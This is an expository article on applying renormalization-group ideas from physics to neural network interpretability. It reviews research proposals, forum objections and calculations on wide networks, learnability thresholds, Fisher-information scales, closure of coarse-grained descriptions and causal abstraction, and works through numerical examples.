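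They also distinguish two cutoffs. A network has finite size and sees finite data, so it resolves structure only down to some level of detail, its implicit cutoff. Networks are conjectured to have such a cutoff along some natural scale, and possible signs of one include sudden drops in the list of kernel eigenvalues and the many directions along which activations hardly vary. The interpretability tool sets an explicit cutoff, for example through the size of an SAE's dictionary. This cutoff can be coarser than the network's, but if it is finer, the tool will draw distinctions that the network never learned.

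Locality is harder to supply. In a magnet, atoms interact mainly with their neighbours, and a good renormalization scheme roughly preserves this at every step, which limits how far a small disturbance can spread. Neurons in an ordinary network layer have no neighbours, because we can shuffle them along with their weights and the network still computes the same function. Any notion of distance must come from elsewhere, such as the positions of tokens in a text, a graph of related data, or the similarity that a kernel assigns to two inputs.

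Locality also depends on the choice of variables. Physicists can describe the two-dimensional Ising magnet in terms of fermions, particles that obey the same statistics as electrons. At the critical point, a natural smoothing step is local in the fermions. The same step is well defined in terms of spins, but it is not local. Similarly, a network that looks tangled in terms of its neurons could look orderly in terms of variables that nobody has found yet.

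The proposals also lack rescaling, the second half of the renormalization step. The numbers in a network have no units, so Greenspan and colleagues say that rescaling would have to rest on principles that are still unknown. Without rescaling, we cannot say whether a coupling has grown or shrunk.

### Why nobody agrees on a scale

Each candidate scale has a coarse end and a fine end, and each has its own problem.

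| Candidate scale | Coarse end | Fine end | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level | composition of an image | texture | built into diffusion models, absent from most language models |
| Context length | topic, speaker, setting | grammar, single tokens | training does not coarse-grain over it |
| Kernel eigenvalue | a few large modes | a long tail of small ones | the kernel itself can change during training |
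| Depth | late layers | early layers | late layers may also add detail |
| Dictionary size | small SAE | large SAE | belongs to the tool, not to the network |

The candidates can also contradict one another. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from a text in Basque, and a model has a feature that equals 1 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere. Another feature equals 1 only when the previous word was "the", about once in 20 tokens. By context length, the Basque feature is coarse because it stays on for pages, and the other is fine because it usually turns off by the next word. A simple spectral method ranks features by variance, which is 0.0001 for the Basque feature and 0.0475 for the other, 475 times larger. A cutoff would therefore remove the Basque feature first.

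The program's view of what counts as a scale has changed. *Renormalization Redux* named width, depth and the data as scales. A year later, Greenspan and colleagues treat width, dataset size and the dimension of an SAE as control parameters, which affect what kind of hierarchy a network forms but do not order its features. Yet they also let dictionary size set an explicit cutoff, and one of the approaches they review uses the amount of data as its scale. They expect that a single natural scale, if one exists, will combine several of the candidates.

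The main reason for optimism in these programs is that physicists can coarse-grain the same system in many ways and often reach the same large-scale theory, so an imperfect choice of scale might do little harm. But this applies to systems whose large-scale theory we already know, and in some cases in physics only one of several schemes gives useful predictions. To show that it holds for networks, someone would have to run two different schemes on one model and show that they agree about an observable.

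### Objections from the forum

The posts drew several objections, some of them from physicists. One reader of the Roadmap doubted that the approach would work because training seems to add detail, and renormalization cannot be run backwards. The program's leaders answered that they did not intend to reverse it. Particle physicists use renormalization to map how theories at different energies relate to one another, and a similar map could help with networks during training. Researchers who study materials use it to simplify a system to a level they choose. This simplification loses information and can be done in many ways, but one can still view an SAE as an example of it.

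This is a reasonable answer, and the diffusion model supports it. A denoiser can add detail because it learned from millions of images what detail usually looks like. Given a heavily noised photograph, it produces a plausible image rather than the original. The added detail comes from the training data, so going from coarse to fine doesn't contradict the physics.

Brill raised a related problem with Greenspan's placement of the data at the coarse end of the flow and the trained network at the fine end. Brill, who later co-authored the organisation's agenda, thought it should be the other way round, because a network that classifies images throws away most of each image to arrive at a label. The answer was that both can be right. During training, a network goes from a simple picture of the data to a richer one. While it processes an input, each layer can be coarser than the one before, although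 the later layers can also be seen as refining the representation. The 2026 agenda has not settled this, and two calculations in its literature review assign the coarse end in opposite ways. In one, the coarse theory contains the patterns that a network can learn, and in the other it is a random network with patterns that it cannot learn.

If a step multiplies a deviation by λ, following the flow in the opposite direction multiplies it by 1/λ. A feature that is irrelevant in one direction is therefore relevant in the other, so calling a feature irrelevant means little without specifying the direction of the flow.

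A more specific objection is that an attention head can connect a word to any earlier word in the text, so a theory of the inputs would not be local. The program's leaders accepted this and said that long-range dependencies only change the kind of renormalization required. Physics partly supports this. In a one-dimensional chain of magnets, couplings between neighbours never produce a phase transition, but couplings that fall off with distance r as 1/r^1.5 do, and renormalization can handle both. But in those chains the strength of each coupling depends only on distance. An attention head's connections depend on the content of the text, which is a bigger departure from the physics than long range is.

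Others pointed out that networks undergo many transitions and that much interesting behaviour happens far from any of them. The reply was that it can still be worth classifying one important transition, such as the change from memorizing training examples to generalizing from them, and that fixed points are useful references even for theories some distance from them. The agenda is more cautious and allows that networks may have no fixed points of the right kind. That might not matter much for safety, since the error estimate for muon decay needed no critical point. Guarantees are probably hardest to get near a critical point, where small changes can have large effects.

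In a comment on *Renormalization Redux*, a field theorist asked what the regulator was. In field theory, a regulator cuts off the part of a calculation one doesn't trust, and physicists are expected to justify it. The authors named the ratio of depth to width and a limit set by the data, and said it was an open problem how to combine them.

Another reader asked whether the approach assumes that a network is much the same throughout. Given chemical readings from every small region of a tiger, in scrambled order, the reader wondered whether field theory could find the tiger's organs or only describe its overall thermodynamics. *Renormalization Redux* replied with the example of a metal that contains impurities. Physicists can treat the regular crystal as a background, follow the few nearest impurities individually, and average over those further away. An interpreter might similarly describe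 a few specific circuits in full and treat all the others as a statistical background. This is an attractive compromise between the two camps in interpretability, but deciding which circuits count as near requires the same missing notion of distance.

The hardest question was who decides what counts as noise, and nobody on the forum answered it. A commenter argued that nothing inside a network can settle this. Even its next-token predictions are a poor guide, because a model might go off on a tangent that may not matter once it returns to the topic. We care about the model's effect on the world, which is hard to measure. The 2026 agenda gives a partial answer by making every scheme name its observables and error budgets. Noise is then whatever can be removed while keeping errors in the observables within budget. Somebody still has to choose the observables, and a scheme that preserves the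 accuracy of next-token prediction may discard what a safety researcher wanted to keep.

Greenspan and colleagues list several ways their scheme could fail. If dropping the fine detail damages performance, the scheme may order features along the wrong scale, put the cutoff at the wrong resolution, or use a notion of relevance that doesn't fit the computation, as in the example with four directions. It may also have dropped a dangerously irrelevant feature, which shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects the observable. Any of the four could cause the damage, so a failed test wouldn't identify which one did. Greenspan and colleagues also worry that their tools may need too much compute to run on the largest models and that guarantees from idealized cases may weaken in real ones.

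### The promised toy model and tool

Greenspan and colleagues want to repeat the recent success of research on superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks in 2022, and within a year SAEs had become a standard tool for finding features in language models. Greenspan and colleagues promise a counterpart to each step.

The counterpart to the tiny networks is a "toy model of renormalization", which should show how features combine and how they depend on scale. Researchers would probably train networks on artificial data whose hierarchy they know. One candidate is the random hierarchy model, an artificial language with a strict grammar. In a small version, a label expands into a pair of symbols, each symbol expands into another pair, and a third round produces eight tokens. Each expansion has two possible pairs, and no two symbols share a pair. A sentence takes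 seven expansions, so each label can produce 2⁷ = 128 sentences.

Such a language meets every requirement for a scheme. Because no two symbols share a pair, we can replace each pair with the symbol it came from, shortening the sentence from eight symbols to four, then two, then one. The level in the tree is the scale, the two members of a pair are neighbours, and the label is the observable. Each symbol can produce either of two pairs, and we can discard which one it produced without causing any error in the label. We still have to find out whether a network trained on such sentences works through the same levels. Real languages are far less regular, and their words and phrases are often ambiguous.

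The second product is a "general renormalization tool", which would extract structure at several scales from real models, as SAEs extract latents. Suggested designs include merging groups of connected activations, as physicists merge blocks of spins, and grouping internal states that predict the same future. Ideally the tool would beat SAEs on every criterion, including whether different training runs find the same features. The plan is to start more modestly, by formalizing the renormalization-like behaviour of existing tools.

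Neither the toy model nor the tool seems to have appeared yet. Principles of Intelligence's *Introducing PIRAMID*, online by July 2026, presents a new research division with separate teams for learning theory, interpretability tools and synthetic data. The division says its work is based on statistical physics in general. The recent work it lists includes a kernel-based method for finding features and a network architecture designed to be easy to interpret, but nothing described as either the toy model or the tool. The theory team hopes to show within a few months that a statistic chosen on theoretical grounds can predict a change in how a real network generalizes. Principles of Intelligence also plans to turn its synthetic datasets into a public benchmark within a year.

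These datasets come closest so far to an ingredient of the toy model. They rely on percolation, in which the sites of a grid are filled at random and form connected clusters. At a critical density, the clusters come in all sizes. Brill treats each cluster as a family of related data points and uses a tree of hidden variables to split it into smaller and smaller groups, which a network could learn as coarse and fine features. He notes that the same cluster is compatible with many trees. A tool could therefore recover a valid hierarchy that differs from the one that generated the data, and a benchmark that scored it against that single tree would count this as a failure.

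## What have renormalization calculations on networks shown?

Physicists were comparing deep learning with renormalization by 2013, more than a decade before the research programs in interpretability. Early papers looked for a resemblance between a network's layers and the steps of a renormalization flow. Later papers calculate something that experiments can check, usually how the average error of many trained networks falls as the training set grows.

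### An exact mapping

The best-known early result comes from Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*. They start from a version of renormalization that Leo Kadanoff devised for magnets. A physicist couples the spins v of the magnet to a smaller set of new spins h through an adjustable function T(v, h), and then sums over v. This leaves an energy function for the new spins alone:

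exp(−H′(h)) = Σ_v exp(T(v, h) − H(v))

Here H(v) is the energy function of the original magnet, in which an arrangement v has probability proportional to exp(−H(v)). The physicist adjusts T so that the sum of exp(−H′) over all arrangements of h stays as close as possible to the original sum over v. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this sum.

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) also has two layers. Its visible units v hold the data, its hidden units h do not, and a joint energy E(v, h) links the two. Training adjusts E until the probabilities it gives to v match the data. Stacking several RBMs, so that the hidden units of one supply the data for the next, gives a deep network. Mehta and Schwab connect the two procedures by setting

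T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h)

Putting this into the first equation cancels H(v) and leaves the sum of exp(−E) over v, which is the RBM's distribution over its hidden units. The coarse magnet and the hidden layer therefore have the same energy function.

This step works for any E, even that of an untrained RBM, because it defines T to make the two sides agree. The more informative part concerns exact coarse-graining, which requires the sum of exp(T(v, h)) over h to equal 1 for every v. An RBM meets this condition when it reproduces the data perfectly, but the condition doesn't guarantee that the hidden spins are useful. Suppose T sets each of M hidden spins by a coin toss, whatever v is. Then exp(T) is 2^(−M) for each of the 2^M arrangements, so the sum is 1 and the free energy is unchanged, although the hidden spins contain no information about the magnet.

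In the same paper, Mehta and Schwab also trained a stack of RBMs on simulated samples of a 40 × 40 Ising magnet, about 8% above its critical temperature. The layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 spins, and a penalty on the weights kept most connections near zero. Nothing in the network's design encoded which spins were neighbours. After training, each hidden unit responded to a compact patch of the magnet, and the patches grew from layer to layer, much like the blocks of spins that Kadanoff merged by hand. The 25 spins of the top layer were enough to reconstruct the broad pattern of a sample.

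At this temperature the correlation length is about 7.5 sites, so a spin's neighbours are its best predictors. A network limited to a few connections therefore benefits from concentrating them on a patch of neighbouring spins. Testing whether the layers also follow the magnet's renormalization flow would require measuring the couplings among the hidden spins and comparing them with the calculated ones. Mehta and Schwab instead compared patches and reconstructions.

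The review *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) calls the paper very influential. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick objected to it in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016). They argue that renormalization is a way to distil wanted information from noise and has little to do with unsupervised learning, in which a network learns patterns in data without being given a target. A physicist using renormalization has already decided to keep the large-scale behaviour, while an RBM is trained only to match its data.

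Schwab and Mehta replied in a comment the same year that their critics had misunderstood Kadanoff's procedure. The mapping is algebraically correct, but the coin-toss example supports the objection, because preserving the free energy does not determine which information to keep. Koch-Janusz and Ringel later made that choice by keeping the variables that carry the most information about distant spins. The mapping applies only to networks built from RBMs, so it does not cover today's language models.

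### Very wide networks

A second line of work starts from the width of a network. Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons and a single output,

f(x) = (w₁h₁(x) + … + w_N h_N(x)) / √N

where hᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ its output weight. Before training, all weights are random and independent. The output is then a scaled sum of N independent terms, and by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as N grows. The outputs for several inputs become jointly Gaussian, which makes f a Gaussian process, meaning a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. If its mean is zero, the kernel K(x, x′), the average of f(x)f(x′) over random networks, determines everything about it.

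At finite width, some of the higher cumulants are nonzero, so the output is not exactly Gaussian. For a hidden layer of N ReLU neurons with Gaussian weights and no offsets, the fourth cumulant of the output divided by the square of its variance is exactly 15/N, or 0.15 for 100 neurons and 0.015 for 1,000. In field theory, these departures from a Gaussian correspond to the interactions that *Renormalization Redux* describes at finite width. Halverson, Maiti and Stoner worked out this correspondence for networks with one hidden layer. In *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence* (2021), Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary extended it to interactions too strong to treat as small corrections. They found that changing the spread of the random weights acts like a renormalization flow, so results for one spread can be used to predict results for another. In their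 book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), Roberts, Yaida and Hanin follow the departures from layer to layer in deep networks.

These flows describe networks at initialization. Erbin and colleagues state that they leave out training, and the layer-by-layer flow of Roberts, Yaida and Hanin also starts from random weights, although their book later covers training. The statistics of a random network describe the functions it tends towards before it has seen any data, but they give an interpreter no information about the features a model learns in training.

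The Gaussian process also describes trained networks in one case. If we train a very wide network for long enough, with weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) and random noise in every step, its outputs follow the original Gaussian process conditioned on the training data. The kernel stays fixed throughout, and researchers call this regime lazy learning.

### Which patterns can a wide network learn?

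In this lazy regime, Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, carry out a renormalization that predicts what the data can teach. They split functions into the kernel's eigenmodes. A random network contains mode k with a random coefficient of variance λₖ, its eigenvalue. The target function contains the same mode with some coefficient yₖ. After training on n examples whose labels have noise of variance σ², the average coefficient in the network is

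fₖ = yₖ × λₖ / (λₖ + σ²/n)

This is the usual rule for combining a first guess of zero, with variance λₖ, and a measurement with error variance σ²/n. The network learns 99% of a mode's true size when λₖ is 100 times σ²/n, half when the two are equal, and 1% when λₖ is a hundredth of σ²/n.

The formula treats each mode separately, which is accurate when both the noise and the number of examples are large. With less noise the modes interfere. A mode far below the threshold keeps nearly all its randomness after training, so it adds an unpredictable amount to the network's output at every training point. This affects the modes that the network can learn in the same way as noise in the labels.

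Howard and colleagues therefore remove the unlearnable modes, starting with the smallest eigenvalues and taking out a thin shell at a time. If the eigenvalues in a shell add up to δc, much less than the current noise, removing the shell raises the noise variance by δc. After many shells with a total of c, the effective noise is

σ_c² = σ² + c

The flow stops at the first learnable mode, where λ = σ_c²/n. By that point, one number, the renormalized noise, has replaced all the modes below it. The derivation averages over all possible training sets and assumes that the modes' values across the data behave like independent Gaussian variables.

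Take eigenvalues λₖ = 1/k², 100 training examples and a noise variance of 0.01. Without renormalization, the threshold is 0.01/100 = 0.0001, which puts the last learnable mode at k = 100. But the eigenvalues beyond a mode K add up to about 1/K, and the flow has to include them. It stops where

1/K² = (0.01 + 1/K) / 100

which gives K ≈ 62. The removed modes contribute 0.016, so the effective noise is 0.026, more than two and a half times the noise in the labels.

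The sharp division into learnable and unlearnable modes is an approximation, because the network partly learns the modes near the threshold. An earlier theory, the eigenlearning framework, adds the unlearned fraction of every mode to the noise and solves for an effective noise consistent with those fractions. In this example, it gives an effective noise of 0.042 and a half-learned mode near k = 49. The table shows the fraction of each mode that the average network learns under the three assumptions.

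| Mode | Noise of 0.01 (not renormalized) | Noise of 0.026 (sharp cutoff) | Noise of 0.042 (eigenlearning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 49 | 81% | 61% | 50% |
| 62 | 72% | 50% | 38% |
| 100 | 50% | 28% | 19% |

Renormalization with a sharp cutoff accounts for about three quarters of the threshold's shift from 100 to 49. It has little effect on the large modes, which the network learns well either way.

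The same reasoning gives scaling laws, which describe how error falls as a power of the amount of data, n. The laws here assume that the kth eigenvalue scales as k^−(1+α), as it roughly does for many real datasets, and that the squared coefficients of the target fall at the same rate. If the label noise is large and fixed, the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)). Without label noise, the only remaining noise comes from the unlearnable modes, and it shrinks as more modes become learnable. The number of learnable modes then grows in proportion to n, and the error falls as n^(−α). For α = 1, four times as much data cuts the error to a half with large label noise and to a quarter with none. Researchers had already derived the noise-free exponent by a different method, so this result serves as a check on the procedure.

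Howard and colleagues also consider modes that are not independent. If a removed mode tends to be large on the same inputs as a remaining mode, it adds more noise on some inputs than on others. They test this on a kernel with two modes, x and x² − 1, for inputs x drawn from a standard Gaussian. The target, x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, has zero average overlap with both modes, so the standard theory predicts that the average network outputs zero. Renormalization predicts a slight negative slope. Simulations with 100 examples, a noise variance of 400 and an eigenvalue of 0.1 for the second mode showed the trend predicted by renormalization. The slope can be at most 0.03 in size here, while the target typically varies by about 11, and Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is small.

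### Rescaling and universality

The shells of unlearnable modes provide coarse-graining but not rescaling, the other half of the renormalization step, which most proposals for networks also lack. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) adds rescaling for data with a power-law spectrum. If the eigenvalue λₖ is k^−(1+α), replacing k by k/ℓ multiplies every eigenvalue by the same constant, ℓ^(1+α). One can therefore remove all modes above 1/ℓ of the old cutoff, relabel mode k as ℓk, and absorb the constant into the units of the output. For example, after removing the upper half of 1,000 modes, one relabels mode 500 as mode 1,000, and the spectrum regains its original shape, which it would not do if it had bumps or gaps.

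Rescaling makes it possible to tell whether a disturbance grows or shrinks under the flow. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add an interaction of strength U that depends on the fourth power of the gap between output and target. This term can come from a network's finite width or from a change in the loss function. In a magnet, an interaction near a fixed point usually has one exponent that sets its growth rate. Here every mode interacts with every other, and some corrections grow more slowly than others by one power of ℓ. The interaction therefore has a range of exponents, which they call a scaling interval. In the simplest case they treat, the interval runs from 1 + 2α to 2 + 2α. Because α is positive, every exponent in the interval is positive, so the interaction is relevant, meaning that it grows under the flow.

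A relevant interaction usually makes systems less alike at large scales, but here the flow stops at the threshold of learnability. More data moves this threshold towards the finer modes, which leaves fewer modes to remove, so the interaction grows less. Two networks with different values of U therefore become more alike as their training sets grow, and both approach the Gaussian process. Peraza Coppola and colleagues call this a form of universality.

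The corrections from the interaction shrink slowly, however. Peraza Coppola and colleagues write the target's squared coefficients as k^−(1+β) and use α = 0.2 and β = 0.3. For the Gaussian process, the error then has two parts, which fall as n^−0.25 and n^−0.17. The slowest correction from the interaction falls as n^−0.33, so its ratio to the slower Gaussian part falls only as n^−0.17. Reducing that ratio tenfold takes a million times as much data. The researchers warn that such corrections may stay significant for any realistic training set. So two networks in the same class can still have visibly different learning curves in practice.

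They tested the flow on simulated learning with 1,000 examples and U = 0.05. It predicted the average error in each mode better than either the plain Gaussian process or a first-order correction to it, and the largest remaining discrepancies were near the threshold of learnability. They then cut the training set to 500 examples. With the settings unchanged, the errors grew. When they used the flow to choose a new noise level and U, the errors in the modes that both systems shared matched those from 1,000 examples.

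The result depends on strong regularization, meaning a strong pull away from fitting the training set closely, so it does not establish a general way to learn as much from half the data. Without the interaction, the theory depends only on the ratio of examples to noise, so halving both changes nothing. The approximation also predicts the same error on the training set as on new data, so it cannot detect overfitting, the main danger when data are scarce. The test does show that the flow can relate systems of different sizes, which could help engineers who tune a small model before training a large one.

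Both tests used at most 1,000 examples, so only the equations support the convergence at very large n. Peraza Coppola and colleagues leave a comparison with real networks to future work. They derive the theory for fully connected networks and add in a footnote that a similar derivation applies to transformers, the architecture of most language models, if another measure of redundancy replaces width.

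### Ordering parameters by what data can reveal

*Bayesian Renormalization* (Berman, Klinger and Stapleton, 2023) orders a model's parameters rather than kernel modes, which are patterns in a network's output. Its scale is the Fisher information, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when its parameters change slightly. Parameters with a large effect are called stiff, and those with a small effect are called sloppy.

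For example, suppose a model predicts y = w₁w₂x with noise of variance 1, both weights equal 1, and x² averages 1. Raising both weights by a small amount changes the prediction, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves it almost unchanged. The Fisher information for these two directions is 2 and 0, so the first is stiff and the second is completely sloppy. In general, n observations determine a direction with Fisher information F to within about 1/√(nF). Fifty observations therefore determine the stiff direction to within about 0.1, while a direction with F = 0.0002 would need 500,000 observations for the same accuracy.

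Berman and colleagues treat learning as a renormalization flow in reverse, because a model can resolve sloppier directions as data accumulate and loses the sloppiest ones first as data are discarded. Their scheme doesn't need a definition of which neurons are neighbours, so it avoids one difficulty in applying renormalization to networks. Where a physical scale exists, it reduces to ordinary renormalization. They tested it on a simple autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and found that it ranked the parameters by how much information they carried.

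The coarse end of this flow is a model that has seen little data, the opposite of the kernel calculation. Howard and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, the Bayesian approach had not yet predicted how well any network generalizes. Its ranking of directions also depends on the data, so a direction that changes the output only on very rare inputs counts as extremely sloppy, much as a ranking by variance puts the Basque feature last.

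### Averages and individual networks

Among these calculations, the renormalized noise comes closest to the kind of scheme Greenspan and colleagues ask for. It has a scale (the eigenvalue), a cutoff (the threshold of learnability), an observable (the average prediction), and a calculated effect of what it leaves out. Someone deciding how much training data to collect could use it without examining the network's internals, as long as the network stays close to the lazy regime.

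An interpreter usually has one trained network and wants to know what it computes. In the example with 62 learnable modes, the finer modes nearly cancel when averaged over many networks, but each network still contains them with its own random coefficients. They typically shift its output by about 0.1 at a given input, compared with a typical output of 1.3 for a random network. The theory predicts the typical size of this shift, but not its sign or the inputs where it is unusually large. Averaging over networks also does not give a worst case, which a safety guarantee would need.

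The lazy regime also leaves out much of what interpretability researchers study. Its kernel is fixed before training, so training only changes how much the network uses each existing pattern. The weak interactions studied by Peraza Coppola and colleagues go slightly beyond this. A language model that has learned to recognize legal citations has probably changed its kernel substantially, which is why some researchers now measure the kernels of trained models directly.

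## How can one tell whether a higher-level description stands on its own?

The theory of very wide networks includes a formula for the effect of the modes it discards, but someone who summarizes a trained language model usually has no such formula. The average of a group of neurons is a useful higher-level variable only if it follows a rule of its own, so that we can predict it without going back to the neurons. The pressure of a gas passes this test. The average of the temperature in Oslo and the price of wheat fails it, because predicting that number means forecasting the weather and the wheat market separately.

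### Grouping the states of a chain

A Markov chain jumps between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. The chain below has four states, and we put states 1 and 2 into block A and states 3 and 4 into block B. The last column gives the total probability of landing in A.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To block A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
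| State 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| State 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| State 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The chain stays in block A with probability 0.9 from either state in A, and moves to A with probability 0.2 from either state in block B. Knowing the exact state therefore gives no better prediction of the next block than knowing only the current block. The blocks form their own Markov chain, a property called closure.

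If the second row is changed to 0.1, 0.4, 0 and 0.5, the chain stays in A with probability 0.5 from state 2 but still 0.9 from state 1. When the chain has just arrived from B, states 1 and 2 are equally likely, and the chance of staying in A is 0.70. The longer the chain remains in A, the more likely it is to be in state 1, so the chance of staying rises to 0.76, then 0.79, and levels off at 0.82. The current block therefore no longer determines the odds for the next one. Knowing the history of the blocks improves the prediction, but not as much as knowing the state would.

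Closure also depends on how we group the states. If we pair state 1 with 3 and state 2 with 4 in the original chain, the probability of staying within the first pair is 0.9 from state 1 but 0.5 from state 3, so this grouping is not closed. Pairing 1 with 4 also fails. Ten states already allow 115,975 groupings, and larger systems allow too many to try them all.

### Three definitions of closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, define closure in three ways. Let X be the full state of a system and Z a summary that we compute from it. Informational closure means that the full state gives no advantage in predicting the summary:

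I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Here I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The equation must hold for futures of any length. For the next step of the original chain, both sides equal 0.37 bits. In the altered chain, the state provides 0.32 bits about the next block, but the block history provides only 0.26, so the block description misses 0.06 bits.

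Causal closure concerns the distinctions that make a difference to Z. First, we group all pasts of X that give the same odds for every future of Z. Then we group the pasts of Z in the same way. Z is causally closed if the two groupings match. In the original chain, both procedures give two groups, one for each block. In the altered chain, the pasts of X fall into three groups, depending on whether the chain is now in state 1, state 2 or block B. The pasts of Z fall into infinitely many, because every further step in A changes the odds. (Researchers have also looked for predictive groupings of this kind in the activations of trained transformers.)

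Rosas and colleagues prove that causal and informational closure always occur together. They add that closure guarantees the results of interventions only if X includes everything that drives the system. Researchers can record every activation of a network, but X would also have to include whatever produces the network's inputs.

Computational closure is a weaker condition. The groups of pasts and the transitions between them form the simplest machine that generates the process. Z is computationally closed if we can get its machine by merging states in the machine for X. Rosas and colleagues connect this with renormalization because one can then coarse-grain the lower-level theory instead of building a new one from coarse data.

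Informational closure implies computational closure for summaries of the present state, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose a device tosses a fair coin one step ahead, so that its state contains both the toss on display and the next one. The display behaves like an ordinary fair coin, whose machine has a single state. We can always merge all the states of a machine into one, so the display is computationally closed. But it is not informationally closed, because the full state contains the next toss and the display's history gives no information about it. A description can therefore match a system's statistics perfectly while leaving out the detail that determines every outcome.

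The device also shows why Rosas and colleagues consider informational closure more robust. If someone opens it and sets the next toss to heads, the display stops behaving like a fair coin. The original four-state chain doesn't have this weakness, because the odds for the next block are the same whichever state within the current block someone puts it in. Mathematicians call such a chain strongly lumpable and have developed algorithms for finding suitable groupings of states. Rosas and colleagues propose using these algorithms to search for closed levels.

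Some closed descriptions are worthless. A summary that always equals 1 is closed, and so is one that contains only random noise unconnected to the rest of the system. In both cases the machine has a single state, so we learn nothing from it about how the system works.

### Symmetry as a source of closure

Rosas (2025) proves in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* that closure follows from a symmetry in some systems. A chain has a symmetry if we can relabel its states without changing any of the transition probabilities. For example, in the original chain we can swap state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4. States that a relabelling turns into one another form a block. Such blocks are always closed, because relabelling only changes the order in which we add up the chances of landing in a block. If a system has several symmetries, using only some of them gives smaller blocks that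 are also closed, so the symmetries produce a hierarchy of closed levels.

Symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary. If we change the first row of the table to 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, states 1 and 2 are no longer interchangeable. But the chain still has probability 0.9 of staying in A from either state, so the blocks remain closed.

Rosas tested the idea on a Hopfield network, a model of memory in which neurons with two possible values settle into one of several stored patterns. The network's 400 neurons, arranged in a square, stored the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections, 24 patterns in total. The theory predicts that one can forecast which letter the network will retrieve without tracking its orientation. Groupings based on these symmetries were substantially better than random groupings of the same size at predicting their own values 250 steps later.

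Rosas built the symmetry into this network by choosing the patterns. A language model has no obvious equivalent. Being able to reorder a layer's neurons doesn't help, because closure requires a symmetry that leaves the weights unchanged.

### Keeping what matters far away

Testing for closure requires a candidate description. An algorithm by Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, searches for the variables itself. It starts from many samples of a physical system, such as arrangements of spins in a magnet, and divides each sample into a small region V, a buffer around it, and the environment E beyond the buffer. It then compresses the region into a few variables H that keep as much information as possible about the environment:

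choose P(H | V) so that I(H; E) is as large as possible

The buffer prevents the algorithm from keeping purely local detail. Suppose a region has two properties, each with two equally likely values. The first agrees 90% of the time with a value that everything outside the region shares. The second agrees 99% of the time with the sites right next to the region but is unrelated to anything further away. Without a buffer, the second property provides 0.92 bits of information about the surroundings and the first only 0.53, so an algorithm with room for one variable would keep the second. With a buffer, the second property provides no information, so the algorithm keeps the first.

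Two restricted Boltzmann machines learn the statistics of the samples, and a third network adjusts H to increase an estimate of the mutual information. The algorithm then tiles each sample with regions and replaces each region with its compressed variables. It repeats the process on the resulting smaller sample, learning new variables.

On the two-dimensional Ising magnet, the algorithm compressed each block of four spins into one variable that depended equally on all four, which is the block spin Kadanoff had introduced by hand. Starting from magnets of 128 × 128 spins and taking up to four steps, Koch-Janusz and Ringel located the critical temperature to within 1%. They estimated the exponent ν as 1.0 ± 0.15. The exact value is 1, and the truncated calculation with two couplings gives 0.64.

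The dimer model, in which dominoes cover a grid so that each site belongs to exactly one domino, was a harder test. The right large-scale variables are quantities that behave like electric fields, rather than the dominoes themselves, and physicists found them through a far from obvious change of variables. The algorithm recovered these fields from samples alone. When Koch-Janusz and Ringel added pairs of spins that were strongly coupled to each other but to nothing else, the algorithm ignored them. They also trained Boltzmann machines only to reproduce the samples, and these found different patterns. Koch-Janusz and Ringel take this as evidence against Mehta and Schwab's claim that such training performs renormalization.

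The width of the buffer sets the scale of the description. A follow-up, *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018), calculates the mutual information directly for a one-dimensional chain of magnets divided into the same regions. In such a chain with K = 1, a spin provides 0.47 bits about its neighbour, 0.08 bits about a spin four places away and 0.003 bits about one ten places away. Almost nothing in the region is worth keeping if the buffer is wide enough, because the region then carries almost no information about the spins beyond the buffer.

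To use this method on a neural network, one must again supply a notion of distance. The method also maximizes an average, so it gives little weight to a variable that matters only in rare cases.

### Matching interventions

Predicting a quantity is not the same as controlling it. A barometer predicts storms, but moving its needle does not change the weather. Similarly, a summary of a network's activations may predict its behaviour without having any part in producing it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, therefore require that interventions match. They take a network and a simple algorithm that might describe it, and assign a separate group of neurons to each variable of the algorithm. A rule τ translates the activations of each group into a value of its variable, and ω translates interventions on the neurons into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm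 is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(result of the network under i) = result of the algorithm under ω(i)

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees, which presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. A natural algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair matches, and then compares them. In a small network built by hand for this task, the first two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when x₁ equals x₂, so together they represent B₁.

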